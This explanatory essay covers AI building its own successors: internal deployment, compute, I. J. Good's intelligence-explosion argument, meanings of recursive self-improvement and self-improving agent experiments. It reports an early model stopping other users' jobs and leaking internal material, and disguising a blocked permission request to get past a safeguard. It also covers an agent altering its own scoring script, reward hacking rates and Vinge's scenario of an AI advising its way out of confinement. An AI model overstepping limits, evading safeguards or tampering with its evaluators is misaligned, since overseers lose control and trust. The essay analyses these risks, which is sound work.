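# Whether AI Could Build Its Own Successors Without Their Being Deployed

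## How an AI model is built, used inside a company and released

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and testing models. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share of it at the companies that develop them, so one system can do a substantial part of the work of building its successor. When successors in turn help build their own successors, researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer can use a new system for its own research before anyone outside the company has access to it, and may never give outsiders access. A chain of successors could therefore be built inside one company, out of public view. How plausible this is depends a good deal on how models are normally built and used.

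### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. If that probability was p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the step over trillions of fragments. A model that has learned to predict text well has also learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. At this stage it can continue a document, but it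 is not yet much use as an assistant.

After a model's initial training, developers refine it through post-training. They use several methods, and the most important for AI research is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the outputs that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues from academia and AI companies, explains that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on automatic checks and that AI research is also suited to them. An agent can change some code, run it and measure the result within a short time. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive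 work in the real world.

### From first snapshot to limited release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic opened to selected partners in April 2026, is unusually well documented. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's training and tests, the company trained it on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Earlier models thus supplied some of its training data. Anthropic then post-trained the model, aiming to produce an assistant that behaves in line with Claude's constitution, the company's published description of how its models should act.

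The company saved copies of the model, called snapshots, at successive points in training and tested them. It also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it used in some of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The systems a developer uses internally are therefore not always the ones outsiders get. Outside groups, including government organisations, examined the model for risks such as cyberattack and loss of human control.

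Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Because of early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities, the company added a 24-hour period in which only a small group could use the first deployable version while staff ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included replaying a week of employees' real coding requests and having security specialists test whether the model would smuggle out its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the restriction, and the model became available for internal use on February 24.

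This was internal deployment, the use of an AI system for real work inside the organisation that developed it. It revealed the most worrying behaviour, which the 24-hour review had missed. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, the model also shut down the similar jobs of every other user. On another occasion it posted internal technical material on a public site, which the user had not wanted. Training and internal use overlapped, because staff used snapshots for their work before the final model existed, and Anthropic adjusted the training of later versions at several points with such incidents in mind.

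On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that a limited set of organisations that maintain important software would get access to the model, for defensive cybersecurity only. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. The company decided against general release largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. External deployment, or release, can therefore mean access for a handful of partners or for the whole public, and internal use also varies in extent.

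### Agents and the software around a model

By itself, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold lets it act over many steps. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a description of the tools it may use, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model outputs a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, works this way.

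A scaffold can restrict a model as well as equip it. Anthropic reports that when an early version of Mythos Preview tried to launch a process with elevated permissions, a Claude Code feature called auto mode blocked it. The model then disguised the request and tried again, and auto mode blocked that too.

Daily work at AI companies changed when models began to take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff first copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into their editors. Coding agents later wrote and edited whole files, and agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The amount of code each engineer contributed had stayed flat for four years, but it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it. The models were also improving over that period, so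 the new software cannot account for the whole rise.

### Three uses of compute

All of this takes compute, the computing capacity of specialised AI chips. Developers divide it among training models, running experiments and inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

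Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference for its products, and that R&D's share was larger in 2024. It also estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Most R&D compute spending goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their budgets when they went public. Three companies make a small sample, and these are shares of money. The final runs' share of the actual calculations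 is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, developers seem to spend far more on finding out what works than on the final runs, and unreleased models are a normal product of that research.

Companies can also move compute from one use to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its newest models, to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning work the company tracked, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

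Research agents add to the demand for inference. Much of reinforcement learning is also inference, because the model generates the attempts that the grader scores. A developer can shift capacity from its customers to its own agents, but it then loses some of the revenue that helps pay for the chips.

### The steps of AI R&D

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the tasks involved in AI research, which helps in judging how much of it such agents could do. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a standard catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. It contains more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the model does large pieces under close direction. The researchers assigned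 the ratings themselves and acknowledge that they are subjective. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every stage, and real training is much less orderly than pretraining followed by post-training.

OpenAI used the same six phases to classify the output of its researchers' coding agents between January and August 2026. Output grew in every phase, though from very different starting levels.

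People still decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Volume of text is a crude measure, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Design covers research ideas and engineering specifications. Models can propose experiments and, given a goal, find their own method, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in their ability to choose the goal.

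Finished models do the most work in the build phase, which consists of writing code and preparing datasets. At Anthropic, they write over four-fifths of the code added to the company's codebase. The run phase consists of keeping training jobs, tests, hardware and customer-facing services working. Monitoring runs was one of the uses of models that grew notably at OpenAI. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days.

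In analysis, models read results and review code, but people are still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. On communication, Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference.

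A task list like this is based on how people do research now. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in quite different ways. For example, agents may not need to write each other memos, and a list based on human workflows would then miss much of what matters.

### Gains in software and gains in hardware

Agents can speed up AI progress through software or hardware, but software advances can benefit further research much sooner. Chan and colleagues define software advances as improvements in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI R&D, and hardware advances as increases in the quantity or quality of chips. If agents find a way to run a model on half the compute, the developer can run about twice as many agents on its existing chips as soon as the change is in place, and those agents can look for further savings. Manufacturing better chips or building larger data centres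 typically takes years. AI already helps design chips, but finished designs still have to wait to be manufactured.

Software gains also vary in speed. A better scaffold or another round of post-training can improve an existing model, while a full training run for a new one can take three months or more.

In the usual cycle, a developer trains a model, its staff use the model as an agent, and the agent's work goes into the next model. Normally, outsiders get to use many of these systems along the way. In an internal loop, the cycle would repeat several times, with each successor doing more of the work on the next, before outsiders used any of the systems. Such a loop might begin during a period of internal use like Mythos Preview's six weeks, but that period was not an example of one. Anthropic attributed the model's unusually large gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and concluded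 that the model did not reach the company's threshold for automated R&D, which is two years of progress compressed into one. It was less confident in its overall conclusion about this risk than it had been for any earlier model.

People ask the question now because developers have made such a loop an explicit aim. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It acknowledged that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core business plan in Anthropic's October prospectus. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear AI systems could advance faster than people's ability to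 control them.

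## I. J. Good's "last invention" and what he meant by it

The idea of machines that design better machines is decades older than the companies now pursuing it. Its best-known statement comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called such a machine the "last invention that man need ever make". The passage is a single paragraph near the beginning of the paper, which is mostly about how a brain or an artificial neural network might store memories and meanings.

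Some writers date Good's paper to 1965 and others to 1966. It appeared in Alt and Rubinoff's *Advances in Computers*, volume 6, which library catalogues date to 1965, as does Virginia Tech's record of a reprint. The publisher's page for the volume lists January 1, 1966, which probably explains the later date. The copyright year, 1965, is the better one to use, though Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and lightly revised it in May 1964.

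### From the definition to the explosion

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that surpassed every mathematician but not every novelist would not meet this definition, nor would one that only equalled the best person in each field.

He then observes that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any engineer and "could design even better machines". This step is hard to fault, because a much better designer than the people who produced the first machine should be able to improve on it, unless it was already at the limit of what is possible. The argument would work equally well for a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines, so Good's definition is stronger than it needs to be.

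Good wrote that once such a machine existed, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. That sentence moves from what the machine could do to what would happen, and it relies on several assumptions. For an explosion to happen, each machine has to design a better one, and someone has to build each design. Improvements also must not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Good does not argue for these assumptions in the paper, and philosophers have since reconstructed the argument with its premises stated explicitly.

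Good did address one obstacle. In a science fiction story he mentions, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable.

In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science, not necessarily without limit. He imagined medicine making giant strides every month. He also took seriously the possibility of a ceiling, with machines that translate and compose music at great speed but without inspiration, and he wondered whether brains above a certain size would become impossible to organise. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, which is a more modest claim than the "unquestionably" he used in 1965.

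### "Need ever make"

The paragraph ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. They might still invent other things, for pleasure or because they distrusted the machine. Good had made a similar point in a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he predicted that it would "no longer be necessary for people to work".

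Many retellings turn Good's remark into a forecast that human invention will stop. An article from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, paraphrases Good as describing the last invention that mankind "will ever make". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat called his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, and a website ran an excerpt under the title *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The difference matters because human invention could stop if machines met every need, but also if they killed everyone.

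In the introduction to his 1965 paper, Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He expected human computer designers to stop taking part, whatever other inventors chose to do.

### The condition

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make ...". Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out the condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* both end the quotation at "make", with a full stop and no sign of a cut. Good is partly to blame, because he repeated the claim without the condition in the conclusions of the same paper.

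The condition applies to the last invention and not to the explosion, which Good called unquestionable in the previous sentence. On his account, a disobedient machine would still set off an explosion. People would then need at least one more invention, a way to control the machine, and they might be unable to produce it.

The condition is also strange because Good supposes that people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. It would therefore have to be cooperative and honest before anyone had a reliable method of making it so. People would also have to recognise sound advice from an adviser far cleverer than they were, and Good gives no reason to expect either.

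His other writings show that the worry lasted. In the IBM lecture he thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In the 1965 paper he tried to estimate the machine's value. C. F. Carter had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, while admitting that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also rejected the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power, in a passage reproduced in lukeprog (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the subject. Good argued that the machine could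 recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

### No mention of users

Good was describing what would now be called internal deployment, with the builders as the first users. His argument relies on the machine doing design work and does not depend on who else has access. He does not mention customers or a product. In the IBM lecture, a machine costing perhaps $100 million immediately starts designing a better one. In the 1962 essay, its makers educate it, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations.

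A chain of successors inside one organisation therefore fits the argument as Good wrote it. He did not ask what the machines would need from outside, so whether the chain would keep going remains an open question. His own examples suggest that they would need something, since a machine that improves itself has to get its new equipment from somewhere, and he expected human instructors to teach the first machine much as they would teach a child.

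### From Turing to Vinge

Good was not the first to expect machines to overtake people quickly. Turing predicted in a 1951 talk that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. But he described machines that improve by conversing with one another and do not die, not machines that design their successors. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to that idea in lectures of 1949, which lukeprog also quotes. He argued that below a critical level of complexity, an automaton can only produce automata simpler than itself. Above that level, each can produce more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive".

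Good first hinted at the idea in a review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's survey of calculating machines. Writing in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". He set out the full sequence at IBM in December 1958, in a lecture mainly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. In that sequence, a good enough machine designs a better one, an "explosion" follows, and people hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. When the 1965 paper describes the explosion, it cites both the review and the lecture.

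Good also made a guess about timing in the lecture that now looks wrong. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. He favoured work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. AI systems became useful long before they were ultraintelligent, as their coding work at Anthropic shows. The long transition Good hoped for has already happened, at least in part, although this does not settle how fast the later stages would go.

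The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought Good's argument to a new audience at a NASA symposium in 1993. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's passage with its condition intact. Vinge called the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress "the Singularity", and argued that the old ways of predicting the future would no longer work after it. He also expected each generation of more intelligent entities to arrive sooner than the one before, which Good's paragraph does not claim.

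Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good had thought the machine might well meet his condition of docility, but Vinge thought the gap in intelligence made that implausible. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans would want. Good's idea of giving the machines the right aims depends on that difference, though he did not explain how to do it.

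### A failed forecast and a change of mind

Good repeatedly predicted when this would happen. At IBM he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. His 1965 paper more cautiously called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That miss alone does not refute a forecast that allowed for failure, but his previous predictions were also too early.

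Good's description of the machine was more accurate than his date for it. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. This describes present-day language models quite well, although he also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. The failed date does not affect his argument, which concerns what would follow if the machine existed, but it shows that he could be confident about the machine's consequences while badly misjudging how hard it would be to build. Vinge's forecast is still open, since he said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

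Good's view of the outcome also changed. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. After Good's death, Barrat visited Virginia Tech and met Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. She remembered that he had changed his mind, and she gave Barrat a short third-person biography Good had written of himself in 1998, when he received an award from the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineering association. Nobody had read it out at the ceremony. In it, Good quoted his old opening sentence and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

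The evidence is good, though it reached the public through one writer. Barrat prints Good's own words, but Pendleton's memory of a change of mind led to the document, so the two sources are not entirely independent. Good's change of mind was also narrower than Barrat's account suggests. Barrat reports Pendleton as saying that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but in the quoted lines Good withdraws only the claim that the machine would save humanity. Good had written about possible extermination forty years earlier. By 1998 he suspected that extermination was the likelier result, because rivalry would push countries to build the machines whether or not anyone had made them docile.

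### If the machine stayed in one laboratory

Suppose that a company built an ultraintelligent machine, kept it in one laboratory and told nobody. The machine could design its successor, and the intelligence explosion could begin as Good described. People elsewhere would still have diseases to cure and engines to improve, and they would go on inventing because they could not use the machine and would not know it existed. The machine would be, at most, the last invention that the laboratory's owners need to make.

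An intelligence explosion could happen without the rest of the world handing its problems to the machine, but it would end the need for human invention only if the machine's results reached the people who would otherwise do the inventing. Good's wording obscures this difference because he writes of "man", as though the whole species shared the machine. His earlier texts include the handover that the famous paragraph leaves out. In the IBM lecture people give their problems to the machines, and in the 1962 essay they let the machines tackle the hardest questions in science.

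Good's wartime work offers a partial comparison. He was one of the main users of Colossus, a code-breaking machine at Bletchley Park that Barrat counts among the early computers. After the war, Churchill ordered the destruction of Bletchley's machines, and the code breakers had to keep silent for thirty years. Engineers elsewhere went on inventing electronic computers without access to Colossus. When Good reviewed Hartree's book in 1951, he suggested a few additions, including a photoelectric machine for factorising numbers, but he could not mention the one he had used. The comparison is limited to secrecy because Colossus could not design anything. The secret machines still had large effects outside Bletchley Park, and Barrat estimates that the work there probably shortened the war by two to four years.

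The people inside the laboratory might still have work to do. Turing thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay adds that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, where the right clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

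Vinge doubted that such a machine would stay confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoners' time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. This escape depends on the masters acting on the advice. A laboratory could refuse to let the machine's suggestions be used outside, but it would still be acting on the machine's advice whenever it built a successor the machine had designed.

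## What counts as recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is newer than the idea Good described. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it from 2001 and may have coined it. People now use the phrase so differently that two companies can seem to contradict each other when they don't. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that RSI had not yet happened. Anthropic meant an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, which OpenAI was not claiming to have.

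In a METR note, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper looked at these uses of the term. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. Everyone agrees that the term involves some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. People disagree about how strong or autonomous that feedback has to be, so the economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

### Five meanings

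In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means any feedback from AI to AI development. METR lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among the people who use the term this way. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and note that most technologies arguably have one. A language model that supplies training text for the next model would qualify.

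Some research papers use the term even more broadly. *AREX* (2026) applies it to an agent that drafts an answer to a question, scores its own confidence, and then either refines the draft or starts again. This loop improves the answer but doesn't change the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticizes the field's vocabulary for conflating "fundamentally different ambitions".

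A second meaning is partial automation of AI R&D, in which AI systems do a substantial share of the work. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI writing most of a company's code does not yet count as RSI, because people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang also thinks AI systems are not yet good enough at judging their own results, and without that judgement a loop may stop after its first round.

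Anthropic's usage is closer to full automation, in which AI systems do all of the work. Cunningham and colleagues define a related state, R&D automatability, which AI reaches when it can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers, perhaps because regulation required it or the company was slow to change.

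Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a situation in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs have stopped growing. METR places the researcher Nathan Lambert's use of RSI near this definition, since he reserves the term for faster-than-exponential growth. Exponential growth is not acceleration in the economists' sense, because a quantity that doubles every year grows at a constant rate. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes the company's version of RSI as a "trajectory of exponentially improving AI", which, taken literally, would not be an acceleration in that sense.

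Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for its strictest meaning, growth without bound in finite time. I. J. Good and most later writers mean something weaker, a speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less.

Suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, that the first takes a year to build, and that each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The building times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time and capability would become infinite. Now suppose instead that the second generation takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Progress still speeds up forever, but the total building time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. Nothing in the real world becomes infinite, so an equation that gives a date for infinite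 capability presumably stops being accurate some time before that date.

### Feedback without acceleration

Computer chips have had feedback for decades, because engineers design new chips on computers that run on old ones. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. The feedback was too weak to sustain even a constant growth rate without more researchers.

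Partial automation can produce a large one-time gain. In a year-long research project, coding might take six months, and deciding what to try and checking the results might take the other six. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would take six months. Better coding agents could not shorten it further, so progress would settle at twice its old speed unless AI also took over some of the deciding and checking. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than with others, which makes such spurts likely.

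Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Each generation works twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement of the same size takes four times as much work. If the first cycle takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. Progress slows even though every system builds a better one. Good overlooks this possibility when he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether real AI research resembles this example is an empirical question. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

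Acceleration could also begin before full automation. The economists' definition requires the number of human researchers to stop growing, but not to fall to zero. A developer with a constant research staff could in principle pass the threshold while people still chose the experiments, so an observer watching only for full automation would miss it.

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Recursive self-improvement requires only the narrow ones to feed back into research. An AI system could therefore keep getting better at AI research without accelerating similarly in medicine or law.

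### Editing a system and building a new one

A developer usually trains a new model and keeps the old one. An old model that helps to build its successor has not itself improved, even though the term "self-improvement" suggests a system that changes itself. Good's paper contains both ideas, since his machine could design a better machine or gradually acquire new equipment. An agent can edit its own code in minutes and undo the change just as quickly, whereas a new model needs a training run, and its abilities may differ from what the people and systems that trained it predicted.

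In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) sort the meanings of self-improvement by which parts of a system may change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. When a model generates its own practice problems, the training data changes too. Weston and Foerster reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that design successively more capable versions of themselves and can change all five parts. In December 2025 they called this vision theoretical. They also include a category for "metaphorical or rhetorical usage", such as media and industry narratives.

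Most experiments that researchers now describe as RSI change a model's scaffold but leave its weights unchanged. The scaffold, which developers sometimes call the harness, is the software around the model. An agent with a better scaffold can search more widely, produce less unnecessary text and catch more of its own mistakes.

### Proof as the test of an improvement

The Gödel machine is the design with the fewest restrictions on what may change, and also the least practical. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal. The goal is a formal measure of expected reward that also accounts for computing time. The machine rewrites any part of its code as soon as it has found a proof that the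 rewrite is useful.

The proof has to show that making the change now is better than not making it, even when the machine could keep searching for a better change. This is why Schmidhuber (2005) could describe the rewrites as globally optimal. The machine may even replace the proof searcher, if the old searcher first proves that the replacement helps.

In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that the design in a certain sense formalises Good's informal remarks about an intelligence explosion. It formalises the part about improvement but not the part about speed. Each rewrite is an improvement relative to the axioms and the goal, but the next proof might take a second or a million years to find, or might not exist. Gödel's theorems imply that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove every truth about itself, so the machine could miss changes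 that would have helped.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation was out of reach until language-model agents became powerful. Those agents made it practical to drop the proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains why proofs are hopeless for such systems with the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. The tool might help, or it might confuse an agent whose model learned to work differently. Researchers have to run the agent to find out, because they can't derive the answer from axioms.

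### Agents that rewrite agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent, which has a command line, a file editor and a language model. At each step the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent, because a weak agent sometimes leads to a strong one later.

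After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. The gains tapered off quickly, which is direct evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. That effect is the recursive part of the experiment, and many systems described as recursively self-improving have not been comparably tested for it.

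The model stayed frozen throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and people had chosen the coding tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits the system. In their transfer tests, the best scaffold solved 33.0% of SWE-bench tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scaffold mattered as well, since the original agent solved only 23.0% and 19.0% with the same two models.

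Later designs allow changes to some of the parts that this one kept fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by judging whole family lines of agents. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that also improves the evaluator. A new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on examples with trusted answers, so the loop still relies on an outside standard.

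Weco AI tested the idea on AI research and announced the result in July 2026. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version replaces the old one only if it earns a higher grade on data that the research agent never sees. Because every version gets the same budget, a higher grade has to come from a better method.

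Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that an eight-day run produced 99 proposed rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection process.

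Much of the change was in routine matters such as prompt length. The first agent put its full history into its prompts, which kept growing. The final agent used short summaries, and on some benchmarks its prompts were about 50 times smaller. It also tried several strategies in parallel instead of always refining its best attempt. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the real aim, fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks. One new rule, meant to avoid lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was benign, but it altered the scoring that was meant to judge the agent from outside.

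In this run, the agent doing the improving was separate from the agent being improved. Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting, while the research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Both models and the rule for accepting rewrites stayed the same. To test whether the gains could compound, Weco put an improved research agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one, in three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

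Weco calls this comparison the "ignition test". Its current system has not passed, and Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account of the July announcement, quotes the company as believing that the system is not near an intelligence explosion.

The two experiments give different impressions of how much recursion adds. A fixed improver soon stopped finding gains in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but one in AIDE² was still finding them at step 85. The most likely explanation is that Weco started with a much stronger improver. If so, some of what looks like self-improvement is a capable agent working through a long list of available fixes.

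### Speeding up the training of the next model

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has contributed to the Gemini models it runs on, though it does not rewrite itself. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the best versions in a database and draws examples from it for later prompts.

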